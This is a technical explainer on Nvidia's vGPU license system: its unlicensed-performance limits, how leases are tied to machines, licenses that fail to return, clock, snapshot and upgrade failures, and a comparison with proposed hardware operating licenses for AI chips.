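| GRID 2.0 | 3 frames per second, resolution of at most 1280×1024, limited GPU resources | At boot |
| GRID 4.1 | None, but Windows users saw warnings | Not applicable |
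| vGPU 5.0 to 6.1 | 3 frames per second, resolution of at most 1280×1024, limited GPU resources, no CUDA | At boot |
| vGPU 6.2 to 8 | 3 frames per second, limited GPU resources, no CUDA | At boot |
| vGPU 11 and later | The staged schedule | After 20 minutes and 24 hours |

Nvidia's surviving GRID 2.0 guide is the August 2016 revision. Its list of changes includes only server settings and the borrowing period, so the restrictions probably date from the launch of vGPU licensing.

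By November 2016, Nvidia had removed the limits. According to the GRID 4.1 guide, vGPUs ran "at full capability even without a license". Windows users saw a warning each time their vGPU failed to get a license, while Linux machines logged the failure. A physical GPU in pass-through mode still needed a license for workstation features, such as support for multiple displays.

This lenient period ended with release 5.0, when Nvidia brought back the old restrictions and disabled CUDA. If an office's license server was down in the morning, its desktops would have run at 3 frames per second as soon as people started them. In release 5.2, Nvidia also shortened the default time a client could work without the server from seven days to one.

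The same release introduced a setting called `LingerInterval`, which kept a license assigned to a machine for a configurable time after shutdown. This let the machine reclaim its license after a reboot, even if the company had more desktops than licenses. Without it, another desktop could take the license during the reboot, and the first user's GPU would be restricted immediately afterward.

According to Nvidia's guide, the limit on screen resolution applied only to the first two versions of release 6. The other restrictions still began at boot in release 8, according to that release's guide.

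Since release 11, an unlicensed vGPU is still limited to 3 frames per second and cannot use CUDA, but only after a day. Under the previous rules, restarting many machines at once would have slowed each one until it got its license.

Release 11 was stricter on physical GPUs than releases 5 and 6. The guides for those earlier releases list the limits on frame rate and CUDA only for vGPUs, and a physical GPU without a workstation license mainly lost display features. The release 11 guide also applies the staged schedule to physical GPUs. At the time, this included AI servers with a whole GPU in pass-through mode, a use for which Nvidia no longer checks licenses.

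Some of Nvidia's help pages still reflect the older rules. The Control Panel text correctly describes a progressive loss of performance, but lists only the restrictions that apply after 24 hours: the cap of 3 frames per second, the limited GPU resources and the loss of CUDA. The list matches the release 8 guide almost word for word, so Nvidia probably updated the introduction and left the old list in place. A related help page still states that an unlicensed GPU runs at reduced capability until it gets a license, without mentioning the 20 minutes at full speed.

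The same confusion affects Nvidia's description of a known fault with LuxMark, a program that tests rendering speed. According to *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), the program crashes on a virtual machine that booted without a license, because it can't create a CUDA object while CUDA is disabled. Under the current schedule, this should happen only after 24 hours. Nvidia doesn't consider the crash a bug in its own software.

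## How licenses are tied to machines, and licenses that fail to return

A license server has to track which machine holds each lease. Nvidia's system normally identifies a machine by its network adapter's MAC address, not by anything in the GPU. A virtual machine can disappear or change its address while the server still has a lease recorded for it. The license then stays out of the pool although nobody is using it.

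### What identifies a client

By default, the server uses the first valid MAC address it finds on the virtual machine, according to Nvidia's client licensing guide. A virtual machine's network adapters are software, so the hypervisor assigns their addresses and an administrator can change them. Node-locked licenses also depend on the MAC address.

Administrators can also search the server's lease list by host name, IP address and "Client Origin Ref". Nvidia doesn't define the last term, but it is probably an ID that the client receives when it first registers. An ID separate from the MAC address would explain why the server can issue several licenses to clients with the same MAC address unless the administrator changes a setting.

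The search fields do not include the GPU's serial number. The sample output in Nvidia's guide lists a vGPU's serial number as "N/A", so the guest driver may not have access to it. Nvidia asks for a card's serial number when a customer activates a bundled AI Enterprise subscription, but apparently not when a client requests a lease.

The number of leases is therefore a poor guide to the number of physical GPUs:

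| Deployment | Physical GPUs | Licenses from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve office desktops sharing one L4 card | 1 | 12 |
| One workstation with four Q-series vGPUs, each on its own card | 4 | 1 |
| One virtual machine with eight compute vGPUs, each using a whole card | 8 | 8 |
| Bare-metal AI server | 8 | 0 |

A virtual machine normally keeps its MAC address when it moves to another host, so it presumably keeps its lease too, even though it now runs on a different chip. An administrator needs the hypervisor's records or a hardware inventory to count the GPUs in use. This hardly matters to a vendor that charges per desktop, but it would matter for an AI chip operating license, which has to apply to a particular chip.

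### Machines that crash or lose power

If a machine crashes or an administrator powers it off from the hypervisor, it keeps its license until the lease ends. If it starts again with the same MAC address, it should recover that license without using a second one. If it doesn't come back, for example because an automated test system deletes it after each run, the license stays unavailable to other machines until the lease ends.

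The first symptom is often that other machines can't get a license. Windows users see a message that the driver failed to acquire one, and the client's log may contain the error "Insufficient count for the requested feature". But Nvidia's troubleshooting page also lists this error for machines whose vGPU type doesn't match the customer's licenses, such as a Q-series vGPU at a company that bought only vPC licenses. For administrators who have run out of licenses, the same page links to instructions for license pools, a feature that Nvidia removed in NLS 4.0.0.

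A more reliable check is to compare the server's list of leases with the hypervisor's list of running machines. A script could do this regularly, using Nvidia's API for listing current leases. An administrator can also set an email alert for when usage passes a chosen percentage of the licenses. If Windows machines fail to return licenses even after a normal shutdown, a firewall may be blocking port 80.

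According to Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025), the licenses become available again after seven days, although the default lease lasts one day. The seven-day figure probably reflects the old default. Nvidia's support team gave the same figure for the Flexera-era server in a reply quoted in forbsy's forum thread *License Server*. The page covers vGPU software 19.0 to 19.3, but Nvidia's documentation index still listed the issue in November 2026, when release 21.1 was current, so the fault persists.

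With default settings, a license should now return within a day. It can still take seven days if somebody has set `LicenseInterval` to 10,080 minutes or chosen a seven-day lease on the server.

The remedy is a shorter `LicenseInterval`. Suppose a test system deletes *d* machines an hour, day and night, without shutting them down. If the lease lasts L hours, the renewal period is a fraction r of the lease, and deletions are spread evenly between renewals, a deleted machine has on average (1 − r ÷ 2) × L hours left on its lease. The number of licenses held by deleted machines is then, on average,

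d × (1 − r ÷ 2) × L.

With ten deletions an hour and a 20% renewal period, the results are:

| Lease | Licenses held by deleted machines |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,512 |
| 1 day | 216 |
| 8 hours | 72 |
| 4 hours | 36 |
| 1 hour | 9 |

If the test system can shut each machine down properly before deleting it, the number of licenses that fail to return falls to almost zero. The customer can then keep long leases as protection against a server failure.

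Unreturned licenses also distort the usage statistics, which Nvidia suggests customers use to estimate how many licenses to buy. If the server counts these licenses as in use, a company could buy extra licenses for machines that no longer exist. The lease history might also show an auditor more simultaneous use than there was, so the hypervisor's records are worth keeping too.

### One machine with two licenses

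A virtual machine can have more than one network adapter. Suppose a machine crashes while it holds a license under the MAC address of adapter A, and an administrator removes that adapter before restarting the machine. The server now identifies the machine by the address of adapter B, treats it as a new client and issues a second license. The first license remains unavailable until its lease expires. The list of leases would probably show the same host name twice, with different MAC addresses.

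This shouldn't happen after a normal shutdown, because the client returns the first license before its network settings change.

The remedy is the client setting `LicenseHostId`, which specifies the MAC address the server should use. The administrator enters the address without punctuation, for example `00005E0053FF`, in the Windows registry or in `gridd.conf` on Linux, and restarts the machine if it already has a license. Nvidia's Linux example has two equals signs after the setting's name, which is probably a typo, since the other settings in the file have one.

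The address should belong to an adapter that the machine will keep. This setting should also not be in a master image, because every machine created from the image would then give the server the same address.

### Pools of temporary desktops

Many companies create employees' virtual desktops from a master image and replace them after use, using software such as Citrix Machine Creation Services or VMware's instant clone technology. Nvidia calls these desktops "non-persistent".

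With instant clones, the software deletes the desktop when its user logs out, without shutting down the operating system cleanly. The client therefore doesn't return its license, as Nvidia explains in *When a licensed client deployed by using VMware instant clone technology is destroyed…*

Suppose a company has 100 licenses for 60 employees, who log in at 9:00, log out at noon and log in again at 13:00. If each login creates a desktop with a new MAC address, the 60 morning desktops would still hold their licenses after lunch. The company would then need 120 licenses, and 20 employees would have unlicensed desktops unless the server issued temporary extra leases.

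Four-hour leases wouldn't solve this. With a 20% renewal period, a desktop deleted at noon would keep its license until sometime between 15:12 and 16:00. With one-hour leases, all the morning's licenses would be available again by 13:00, but a server failure would affect running desktops within an hour.

Nvidia classifies the instant-clone problem as "Not an NVIDIA bug". Its workaround is to create all the machines in the pool in advance and assign users to whichever desktop is free. New desktops can then reuse the MAC addresses of deleted ones.

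On NLS, reusing addresses is probably not enough. The administrator also has to turn on support for non-persistent desktop pools. The server then checks whether a new client matches one that already has a license and, if so, clears the old lease before issuing a new one. In the example, the afternoon's leases would replace the morning's, and the company would need only 60 licenses.

Nvidia's user guide for version 3.6.1 gives three ways to match clients:

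- **MAC address** suits a pool that reuses addresses.
- **Host name** suits a pool that reuses names but gives each new machine a new address.
- **Host name or MAC address** covers both cases, but probably carries the greatest risk of matching two different machines.

For example, two offices might share a license server and both have a desktop called `design-01`. With host-name matching, starting the desktop in one office could clear the other desktop's lease while someone was still using it. The administrator should therefore make sure names are unique before choosing this option. Nvidia doesn't allow non-persistent support on a server whose allocation is in node-locked mode.

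### What administrators have reported

The following accounts are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is. They mostly concern the Flexera-era server, which gave administrators fewer ways to recover licenses than NLS does.

In the Nvidia forum thread *VMware Horizon 7.9 instant clone and Nvidia license*, Igor reported that a pool for 180 users kept running out of licenses. Logging out didn't release them, and the machines didn't shut down properly. Another participant replied that clients take licenses at power-on by design and suggested keeping the machines off until users needed them.

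Administrators can now tie the license to login and logout with `EnableLicenseOnLogin`. This could help a pool like Igor's, but Nvidia doesn't say whether an instant clone has time to return its license at logout before the pool software deletes it, so administrators should test this before relying on it.

Pascal was running VMware Horizon desktops on several Nvidia M10 cards. He used eight-hour leases and set `LingerInterval` to 0 so that machines wouldn't keep their licenses after shutdown, but the server still showed more licenses in use than he expected. Some machine names also appeared twice, which could mean that the pool reused names but not MAC addresses. If so, host-name matching on NLS might have fixed the problem. Pascal planned to try the 240-minute setting that had worked for another administrator, but didn't report the result.

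In the *License Server* thread, forbsy complained that a newly installed server no longer had an option to delete a client and free its license. An Nvidia employee replied that Flexera had removed the feature and suggested shorter leases. Nvidia's support team later provided a 17-step procedure for clearing the server's stored license data and reloading the licenses. The user who posted the procedure said it worked but wasn't elegant. They had restarted every virtual machine afterward.

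The blog post *Releasing NVIDIA RTX Virtual Workstation License(s) on the License Server Manager* (29 December 2021) describes a similar repair. Deleted desktops kept their licenses, for example when the administrator deployed a set of desktops and had to replace them the same evening to change their GPU memory. He didn't want leases shorter than one day in case the license server failed, so he stopped the server, renamed its data folder, restarted the server and loaded the license file again. An Nvidia support engineer had told him that this wouldn't disrupt desktops already in use.

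### Limits on releasing licenses by hand

NLS lets an administrator release a lease on the portal for CLS or on the appliance for DLS. The guide for version 3.6.1 sets these limits, and Nvidia's release notes for version 4.0.0 list no change to them:

| Type of release | Limit |
|---|---|
| Individual leases | 10% of the allocated licenses in a rolling day |
| Bulk release of selected leases | Five times, then a reset |
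| Node-locked licenses | None |

A CLS customer resets the bulk limit with a command on the portal. A DLS customer downloads a token from the portal and uploads it to the appliance, so the operator of an air-gapped appliance has to carry the token in. Customers can't reset the limit until they have used all five releases. Nvidia's wording, "5 times for any license from the server", doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the whole server or to each license separately.

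Nvidia doesn't give a reason for these limits, but they probably prevent customers from running more machines than they have paid for. After its license is released, a running machine can probably continue at full performance until its next renewal, and perhaps until its original lease expires.

Without a limit on releases, a company with 100 licenses could start 100 desktops, release all their leases and start 100 more. If each released machine kept working until its lease expired, a limit of ten individual releases a day would allow at most ten extra machines at a time with one-day leases, or 70 with seven-day leases.

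A bulk release could free all 100 licenses at once, which is probably why Nvidia requires a visit to the portal after five. Nvidia can presumably see how often a customer resets the limit there. Customers could have misused the old server in the same way, since clearing its data store made every license available again while existing desktops kept running.

It's less clear why node-locked licenses have no limit, since an offline machine could keep working for much longer after a release. One possible reason is that the customer must generate a new file to move a license to another machine, which gives Nvidia a record of the transfer.

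### An example with 30 crashed desktops

Suppose a company has 100 vPC licenses and 100 running desktops. At noon on Monday, 30 of them crash. The administrator immediately replaces them with 30 new desktops that have new names and MAC addresses, while the other 70 keep running. The leases last one day with a 20% renewal period, and the crashed desktops' most recent renewals are evenly spread.

If the administrator just waits, the first of the 30 licenses becomes available at 7:12 on Tuesday and the last at noon, 24 hours after the crash.

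The administrator can also release ten leases individually on Monday. The best ten to release are those with the latest expiry times, because the other 20 then expire between 7:12 and 10:24 on Tuesday. By then, 22.4 hours after the crash, all the new desktops can have licenses. The administrator can't release another ten individually until noon on Tuesday, which is too late to help.

The administrator can free all 30 leases at once with a bulk release. The new desktops should then receive licenses within a few minutes, when they next send a request. If they get them within 20 minutes of booting, their GPUs will not slow down.

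| Method | Time until all 30 can have licenses, one-day leases | Same, seven-day leases |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 24 hours | 168 hours |
| Individual releases, with expiry | 22.4 hours | 48 hours |
| One bulk release | A few minutes | A few minutes |

With seven-day leases, the administrator can release ten leases a day from Monday to Wednesday, so releasing them individually saves five days. With one-day leases, doing this saves less than two hours for the last desktop, although ten users get their licenses almost a day earlier.

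These times leave out the server's temporary extra leases, which might cover ten of the new desktops immediately. If the new desktops reused the old names or addresses and the administrator had turned on the matching type of non-persistent support, the server would clear the old leases itself, and the company could save its five bulk releases for another failure.

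## Clock, snapshot and upgrade failures

A client may fail to get a license even when the customer has enough licenses and a working network. A clock may be wrong, an administrator may have restored the license server from an old snapshot, or the server may be too old for the client's driver. The unlicensed client then slows down on the usual schedule, whether or not the customer has paid.

### Clocks that disagree

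The ten-minute limit on the difference between a client's clock and the server's is meant to stop people from turning clocks back, but it can also block honest customers. Nvidia lists this problem as "Not a bug". According to its *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), the error message is "The allowed time to process response has expired" and can appear with both CLS and DLS.

Suppose a lease runs until 8:00 on Tuesday. If a user set the client's clock back 24 hours on Monday evening, the driver might keep the GPU at full performance until 8:00 on Wednesday. The ten-minute limit would prevent the client from getting another license until the user corrected the clock.

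The check compares the client's clock with the server's, so it works only when the client contacts the server. A disconnected client whose clock is set back might stay licensed after its lease expires, unless the driver can detect the change by itself. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page warns that a client may fail to get a license if its clock "is adjusted too far back in time". The warning could refer to a second check in the driver, or just to the ten-minute limit.

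Nvidia names daylight saving time as a common innocent cause. If the client or the server fails to adjust, the two clocks are an hour apart, six times the limit. A computer that keeps universal time and converts it for display shouldn't have this problem. The problem probably affects machines whose hardware clock holds local time, or whose users correct the displayed time by hand. Nvidia recommends turning on automatic adjustment in Windows, or using the `hwclock` command on Linux.

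In the United States and Europe, the clocks change early on a Sunday, so an office might not notice the fault until Monday. Desktops that boot at 8:00 would get no license and slow down at 8:20. If the DLS appliance has the wrong time, all its clients fail together. If only the virtual machines on one host fail, that host's clock is a more likely cause. With CLS, Nvidia maintains the server's clock, so the administrator should check the client first.

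Clocks also drift. If a client gained one second a day and the appliance lost one, they would be ten minutes apart after 300 days, and licensing could fail even though nobody had changed anything. Nvidia recommends the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which synchronizes computers with a reference clock. On a virtual machine appliance, the administrator enters the time servers on the settings page after installing a license allocation. For a container, the administrator sets up NTP on the host. An air-gapped network needs its own time server.

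Air-gapped Windows clients can fail to verify timestamps even when their clocks are correct. Nvidia's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* explains that this happens when Windows lacks the necessary root certificates, which normally arrive through Windows updates. The driver then fails to create the folder for the client configuration token. Creating the folder by hand doesn't let the client get a license, so the administrator has to check the certificates.

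### Restoring a license server from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine at one moment. Nvidia advises customers to take one before upgrading a DLS appliance, so they can go back if the upgrade fails. But after an administrator restores the snapshot, the appliance shows a message about "a change in the underlying infrastructure" and stops creating client configuration tokens. To remove the block, the administrator downloads a snapshot reset token from the portal and uploads it to the appliance.

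Nvidia doesn't explain why, but a restored appliance could lend the same licenses twice. Suppose a company with 100 licenses takes a snapshot at 7:00, when no desktop is on. By 9:00, 100 desktops have one-day leases. If an administrator restores the snapshot at 10:00, the appliance will list all 100 licenses as free and could lend them to another 100 desktops. The first 100 desktops could keep working for a while, as they could after a bulk release.

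A customer could also run the copy alongside the original. Both would have the same license file, so together they could license 200 desktops while the file remained valid. Clients would need a new client token to reach a copy at a new address, which is probably why Nvidia blocks new tokens and not leases.

The block doesn't appear to affect clients that already have a token, and an administrator can probably set up new clients by copying an existing one. The block matters more if the appliance's address has changed or the administrator has to rebuild a cluster, because either can require a new token.

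An old snapshot can also make the appliance count too many licenses as in use. If the company took the snapshot at 17:00 on Monday, with all 100 desktops running, and restored it at 9:00 on Tuesday, the records could show 100 leases that the desktops had already returned. Desktops with the same MAC addresses should recover their licenses, but new desktops might find none available until the old leases expired. Taking the snapshot just before the upgrade keeps both errors small.

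DLS has a separate defense against duplicates in a cluster. An appliance disables its own license server and displays a warning if it detects another appliance using the same IP address as a cluster member. This can happen when somebody starts a replacement for an offline appliance. Nvidia's stated aim is to prevent data corruption, not overuse of licenses. The administrator removes the duplicate address and turns the license server back on.

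An air-gapped site has to carry in the reset token as another file. If the site's security checks take two days, the appliance can't create client tokens during that time. Nvidia doesn't specify whether a customer can download the reset token in advance, so the site should ask before starting an upgrade. It should also save a current client token outside the appliance.

Snapshots are a poor way to create additional appliances, because on VMware ESXi, Hyper-V and KVM an administrator can't enlarge the disk of an appliance made from a clone or a snapshot. Nvidia tells customers to import each appliance from the original image.

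### New drivers and old servers

Clients running vGPU software 18.0 or later, or AI Enterprise 6.0 or later, can't get a license from a DLS appliance older than version 3.4. Nvidia links this to "enhanced licensing security" in the newer drivers but doesn't describe what changed. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software R570 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes*, CLS customers don't have to do anything because the cloud service meets the requirement automatically.

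A quick test can miss this failure because a client with a new driver works normally for 20 minutes after boot. An administrator who upgraded one desktop and tried a few programs might approve the driver for the whole company, and every upgraded desktop would then become slow. An administrator can check for the failure in less than a minute by running `nvidia-smi -q` and looking for a license expiry date.

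The guest driver must also be compatible with the Virtual GPU Manager on the host. The release 18 manager works with guest drivers from releases 17 and 18, but a release 18 guest driver needs a release 18 manager. If the two are incompatible, the vGPU doesn't load, so an administrator can tell this failure from a licensing fault.

A safe order for moving from release 17 to release 18 is:

1. Take a snapshot of the DLS appliance and save a copy of the client configuration token elsewhere.
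2. Upgrade the appliance to version 3.4 or later.
3. Download a new license file and install it.
4. Confirm that a client with the old driver can still get a license.
5. Upgrade the Virtual GPU Manager on the hosts.
6. Upgrade the guest driver on one client, check its license, and then upgrade the others.

Nvidia tells customers to upgrade the appliance and update its license file before they upgrade the drivers. The compatibility rules determine the order of the host and guest upgrades, and the tests are ordinary precautions. A customer moving from release 16 to release 18 has to go through release 17 to keep its vGPUs working throughout, because the release 18 manager doesn't support release 16 guest drivers.

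It's important to finish testing the appliance before upgrading the clients. If a fault later forced the administrator to restore version 3.3, clients already on release 18 couldn't get licenses.

### Upgrade methods and downtime

In an in-place upgrade, the administrator installs the new software over the old on the same appliance. In a cluster, the administrator upgrades the primary last. Nvidia says this method causes no disruption, but its detailed instructions suggest some. On a virtual machine, a single appliance continues to serve licenses only while it is running, and its services can take up to ten minutes to start at the end of the upgrade. With containers, the administrator first stops the appliance.

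An in-place upgrade of a virtual machine also leaves some parts unchanged, including the operating system packages, administration scripts and NTP settings. A customer who is upgrading to fix a fault in one of these needs a file-based upgrade.

A file-based upgrade moves the data to a new appliance:

1. The administrator starts the upgrade on the old appliance, which blocks changes to it.
2. The administrator installs the new appliance and downloads a migration token from it.
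3. The administrator uploads that token to the old appliance, which produces a migration file.
4. The administrator uploads the migration file to the new appliance.

A single appliance stops serving licenses at the first step of Nvidia's order. A new virtual machine appliance takes about 15 minutes to install and start, so the downtime would be at least that long. An administrator could probably shorten it by installing the new appliance beforehand.

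In a cluster, the old primary keeps serving licenses during the move, but the upgrade erases the secondaries and removes them from the cluster. The administrator later copies over any leases that changed during the move and rebuilds the cluster, which takes about ten more minutes. Nvidia warns that some clients may temporarily fail to get licenses during the rebuild, and that clients that keep failing need a restart.

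| Method | Single appliance | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| In-place, virtual machine | Possible gap of up to ten minutes while services start | Probably a short failover |
| In-place, containers | Down until the new containers start | Other members should continue to serve |
| File-based | Down until the migration finishes | Old primary continues to serve, with possible brief failures during rebuilding |

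The main risk is to clients that boot while the license server is down. If it is down for 30 minutes, a client that boots at the beginning could be slow for about ten minutes, so the best time to take the server down is when few clients are likely to boot.

The file-based method doesn't transfer the old appliance's event records. A customer that wants them for troubleshooting or an audit should export them first.

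Nvidia no longer supports "Online Upgrade" for moving to version 4.0.0, which leaves the in-place, file-based and portal-assisted methods. The guide for version 3.6.1 describes file-based upgrades as the replacement for portal-assisted ones. File-based upgrades work only from version 3.3.0 onward, so the portal-assisted method is probably for older appliances. It would be less convenient for an air-gapped site, because the customer has to upload a file to the portal.

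Version 4.0.0 also gives a clearer error when an administrator uploads an upgrade file made for a different appliance. Another fix stops an appliance from keeping an outdated identity after it joins a cluster, which could help customers who rebuild clusters after an upgrade.

### Licenses lost after an upgrade

Nvidia confirms that upgrading the Linux driver from an RPM package, a format that Red Hat and related systems use, prevents a previously licensed machine from getting a license (*After an upgrade of the Linux graphics driver from an RPM package*, 2026). Restarting the licensing service, `nvidia-gridd`, produces the error "Unit not found", so the upgrade has probably removed the service's definition. The workaround is to remove the old driver completely before installing the new one. Nvidia lists the fault as open for releases 19.0 to 19.4.

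In the forum thread *Client fails to aquire license after driver upgrade. ESXI Host, Ubuntu Client*, an administrator upgraded the host and its Ubuntu clients from driver 460 to 535. The upgrade seemed to succeed, but the clients could no longer get licenses. The earlier log shows a license from a server on port 7070, which the Flexera-era server used. Drivers from branch 525 onward require NLS, so the new driver was probably incompatible with the old server.

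In *DLS IP Resets Itself*, another administrator moved from DLS 1.1 to a new virtual machine with version 2.0, then tried to give the new appliance the old one's IP address. Judging by the title, the change didn't last. This could cut off every client whose token contains the old address. Nvidia's guide describes a similar fault on VMware, where the original address returns at the next restart if the administrator set it during installation and later changed it by another method. But the button for changing the address should be inactive in that situation, and this administrator was able to use it, so the cause may have been different.

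Cloud customers can also rent ready-made virtual machine images with Nvidia's workstation software. In October 2025, a customer reported on Nvidia's developer forum that licensing had failed on one of these images from Oracle's cloud marketplace. Nobody had replied by late January 2026, and the report alone doesn't establish whether Nvidia, Oracle or the customer's settings caused the failure.

Neither Nvidia's issue lists nor users' posts show how often failures occur. The lists identify the affected releases but not how many customers had problems, and people whose upgrades succeed rarely post about them.

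### When the license status is wrong

An administrator investigating any of these faults needs to know whether the client has a license, but some of the displays can be misleading:

| Display | Possible actual state |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Control Panel shows "unlicensed" while several people are logged in | The client has a valid license |
| `nvidia-smi -q` shows "Licensed" with no expiry date | The use is contract-only, and the driver has no lease |
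| `nvidia-smi vgpu -q` shows "N/A" after an RPM upgrade | Licensing has stopped working |
| The server lists a lease for a machine | The machine has crashed or no longer exists |

The Control Panel can show the wrong license status because it fails to update its settings for remote sessions when several sessions, or none, are active, according to Nvidia (2026). This is most likely to affect shared session hosts, where dozens of people may use one virtual machine. An administrator who trusted the display might reboot a correctly licensed host and disconnect everyone using it. `nvidia-smi` and the license server both show the correct status.

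The same fault can crash a Windows service called NVIDIA Display Container when a user reconnects to a session. Windows clients record licensing events in this service's log, so the service probably handles license requests too. Nvidia doesn't explain whether the crash interrupts renewals. On an affected host, an administrator could check whether the license's expiry time still moves forward after a user reconnects.

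## Comparison with proposed operating licenses for AI chips

Nvidia's license system controls optional features that customers buy, and an H100 without the virtualization drivers works at full speed with no license. Under an AI chip operating license, the chip itself would need a current authorization and would stop or slow down without one. Governments could use such licenses to make smuggled or stolen chips useless or to halt dangerous AI training in an emergency.

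### How an operating license would work

Two American research organizations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published the idea of operating licenses for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a hardened security module on every data-center AI chip. The module would let the chip operate only with up-to-date firmware (the software built into the chip) and, where the rules require it, an up-to-date license. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote about hardware-enabled governance. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) credits both groups with the mechanism, called offline licensing, and works out the simplest version he could.

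In Petrie's design, a license is a small file with a license number, the ID of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs the file digitally so that the chip can detect a forgery. The chip then works as follows:

1. At boot, it searches its own memory for a license with a valid signature, the right chip ID and a higher number than any license it has used before.
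2. It records the license number permanently, so that nobody can use the license again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It works normally while the meter counts down.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and searches for another license. If there isn't one, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version would take six. He also estimated that a firmware update could bring the mechanism to new and existing chips within a year.

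A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, and each block controls something the chip needs to function, such as part of its addition circuits or the routing of data. A block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the chip's authorizer, who returns a license that works only with that number. The block then allows a certain number of operations before it needs another license. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

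Other researchers want the chip to enforce more detailed rules than whether it can run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-part study of "flexHEGs" for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers a "guarantee processor", which would check that the chip's work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect it from tampering. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* describes one possible rule, under which the chip would need an unexpired license only for computations in a certain size range. A university could then run small jobs without a license, while a company training a very large model would need one.

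This work hardly mentions Nvidia's vGPU licensing. Petrie's 2024 paper cites Nvidia's H100 product brief and the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put into some of its GPUs in 2021, but not its license servers. His 2025 paper doesn't discuss them either. In its summary, CNAS compares operating licenses to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software and says some businesses already use hardware licenses of this kind, without giving an example.

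Like Nvidia's vGPU licenses, Intel's On Demand program sold additional functions on a processor that worked without them. Customers could pay to activate extra accelerators in Intel's Xeon processors, permanently or according to use. Intel appears to have dropped the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*.

### The parts side by side

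The table compares Nvidia's licenses with Petrie's two designs, the most detailed of the proposals. He reports no prototype of either design.

| Part | Nvidia vGPU license | Petrie's firmware design (2024) | Petrie's security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nvidia, through its own server or the customer's | A regulator | An authorizer, such as a regulator or a group of countries |
| Bound to | A virtual machine or host, normally by MAC address | One chip, by its device ID | One random number from one block |
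| Enforced by | Apparently the driver | Firmware | Circuits |
| Unit | Calendar time | Clock cycles | Operations |
| Delivery without a network | Customer's own server, or a node-locked file | License files for listed chip IDs | Owner carries random numbers out and licenses in |
| At expiry | GPU slows down | Chip halts | Block stops the function it controls |
| Owner | A customer with a contract | Possibly a smuggler or thief | Possibly a billion-dollar secret project, or a state |

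### Who issues the license, and for what

Nvidia has a commercial reason to renew the license of any customer who pays. A regulator would decide on other grounds, such as whether the owner obtained the chip legally and whether the chip is still where the owner said it was. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the license. Petrie would rather keep manufacturers out of the decision, because a company might approve a license just to avoid bad publicity from refusing it. He suggests that manufacturers distribute the approved licenses from their existing servers. Nvidia's portal already delivers license files to customers, so the company could probably do this.

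The proposals have no equivalent of Nvidia's on-premises license server (DLS). With DLS, Nvidia gives the customer a stock of licenses, which the customer's own appliance can lend out for up to three years. A regulator who gave a suspected smuggler licenses on these terms could not stop the chips during that time.

An operating license also has to apply to the chip rather than the computer that uses it. A bare-metal server with eight GPUs requests no vGPU licenses but would need eight operating licenses, while a card shared by twelve office desktops would need only one. The chip's ID therefore has to be very hard to change, or one license could be used for thousands of chips. A MAC address would not work because an administrator can edit it.

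### Driver, firmware and circuits

Nvidia's license check appears to run in the driver, on a computer that the customer controls. Petrie's firmware design instead relies on the chip to reject altered firmware. According to the product brief he cites, the H100 checks its firmware's signature before booting and blocks older versions. He infers that the H100 has the most important security features his design needs, but he couldn't tell how much protected memory is left for recording used licenses.

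That memory could be the main constraint. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused permanent bits. If each license used one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, week-long licenses would use them all in less than two years. To last five years, each license would have to run for at least 18 days, or six months if the chip had only ten bits. The regulator would then have to wait that long for a chip to stop. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead request fresh authorization each time it boots, which needs no record of old licenses but makes the system more complicated.

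The security blocks of the 2025 design cannot be added to existing chips, but they are much harder to defeat, because an attacker would have to get around most of them without damaging nearby circuits. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success.

The blocks also add parts that can fail for honest owners. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing to work, and one refusal was enough to spoil a computation, about 1% of chips would be faulty. A data center with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 faulty ones. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the usual chip testing methods to control the risk, since modern chips already contain many blocks from outside suppliers.

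### Cycles, days and deliveries

An Nvidia lease keeps running while the machine is off, whereas a license measured in clock cycles runs down only while the chip is on. The cycle-based license doesn't depend on the date, so the chip has no date to check against a server's. However, in both of Petrie's designs the owner loses the unused allowance when the chip loses power. This would seldom affect a data center that runs its chips around the clock, but a laboratory that switched its chips off every evening would lose most of each week-long license.

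Longer licenses protect the owner from an outage, but the regulator has to wait longer to stop a chip. Nvidia's customers face a similar trade-off when they choose a lease length. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. In the firmware design, the chip could also store several licenses to avoid interruptions. If a chip had just started the first of four week-long licenses when the regulator stopped issuing them, it could run for another 28 days. An owner might save up licenses for that situation, so Petrie suggests that regulators should ask for signed evidence that the chip has used its old licenses before they issue more.

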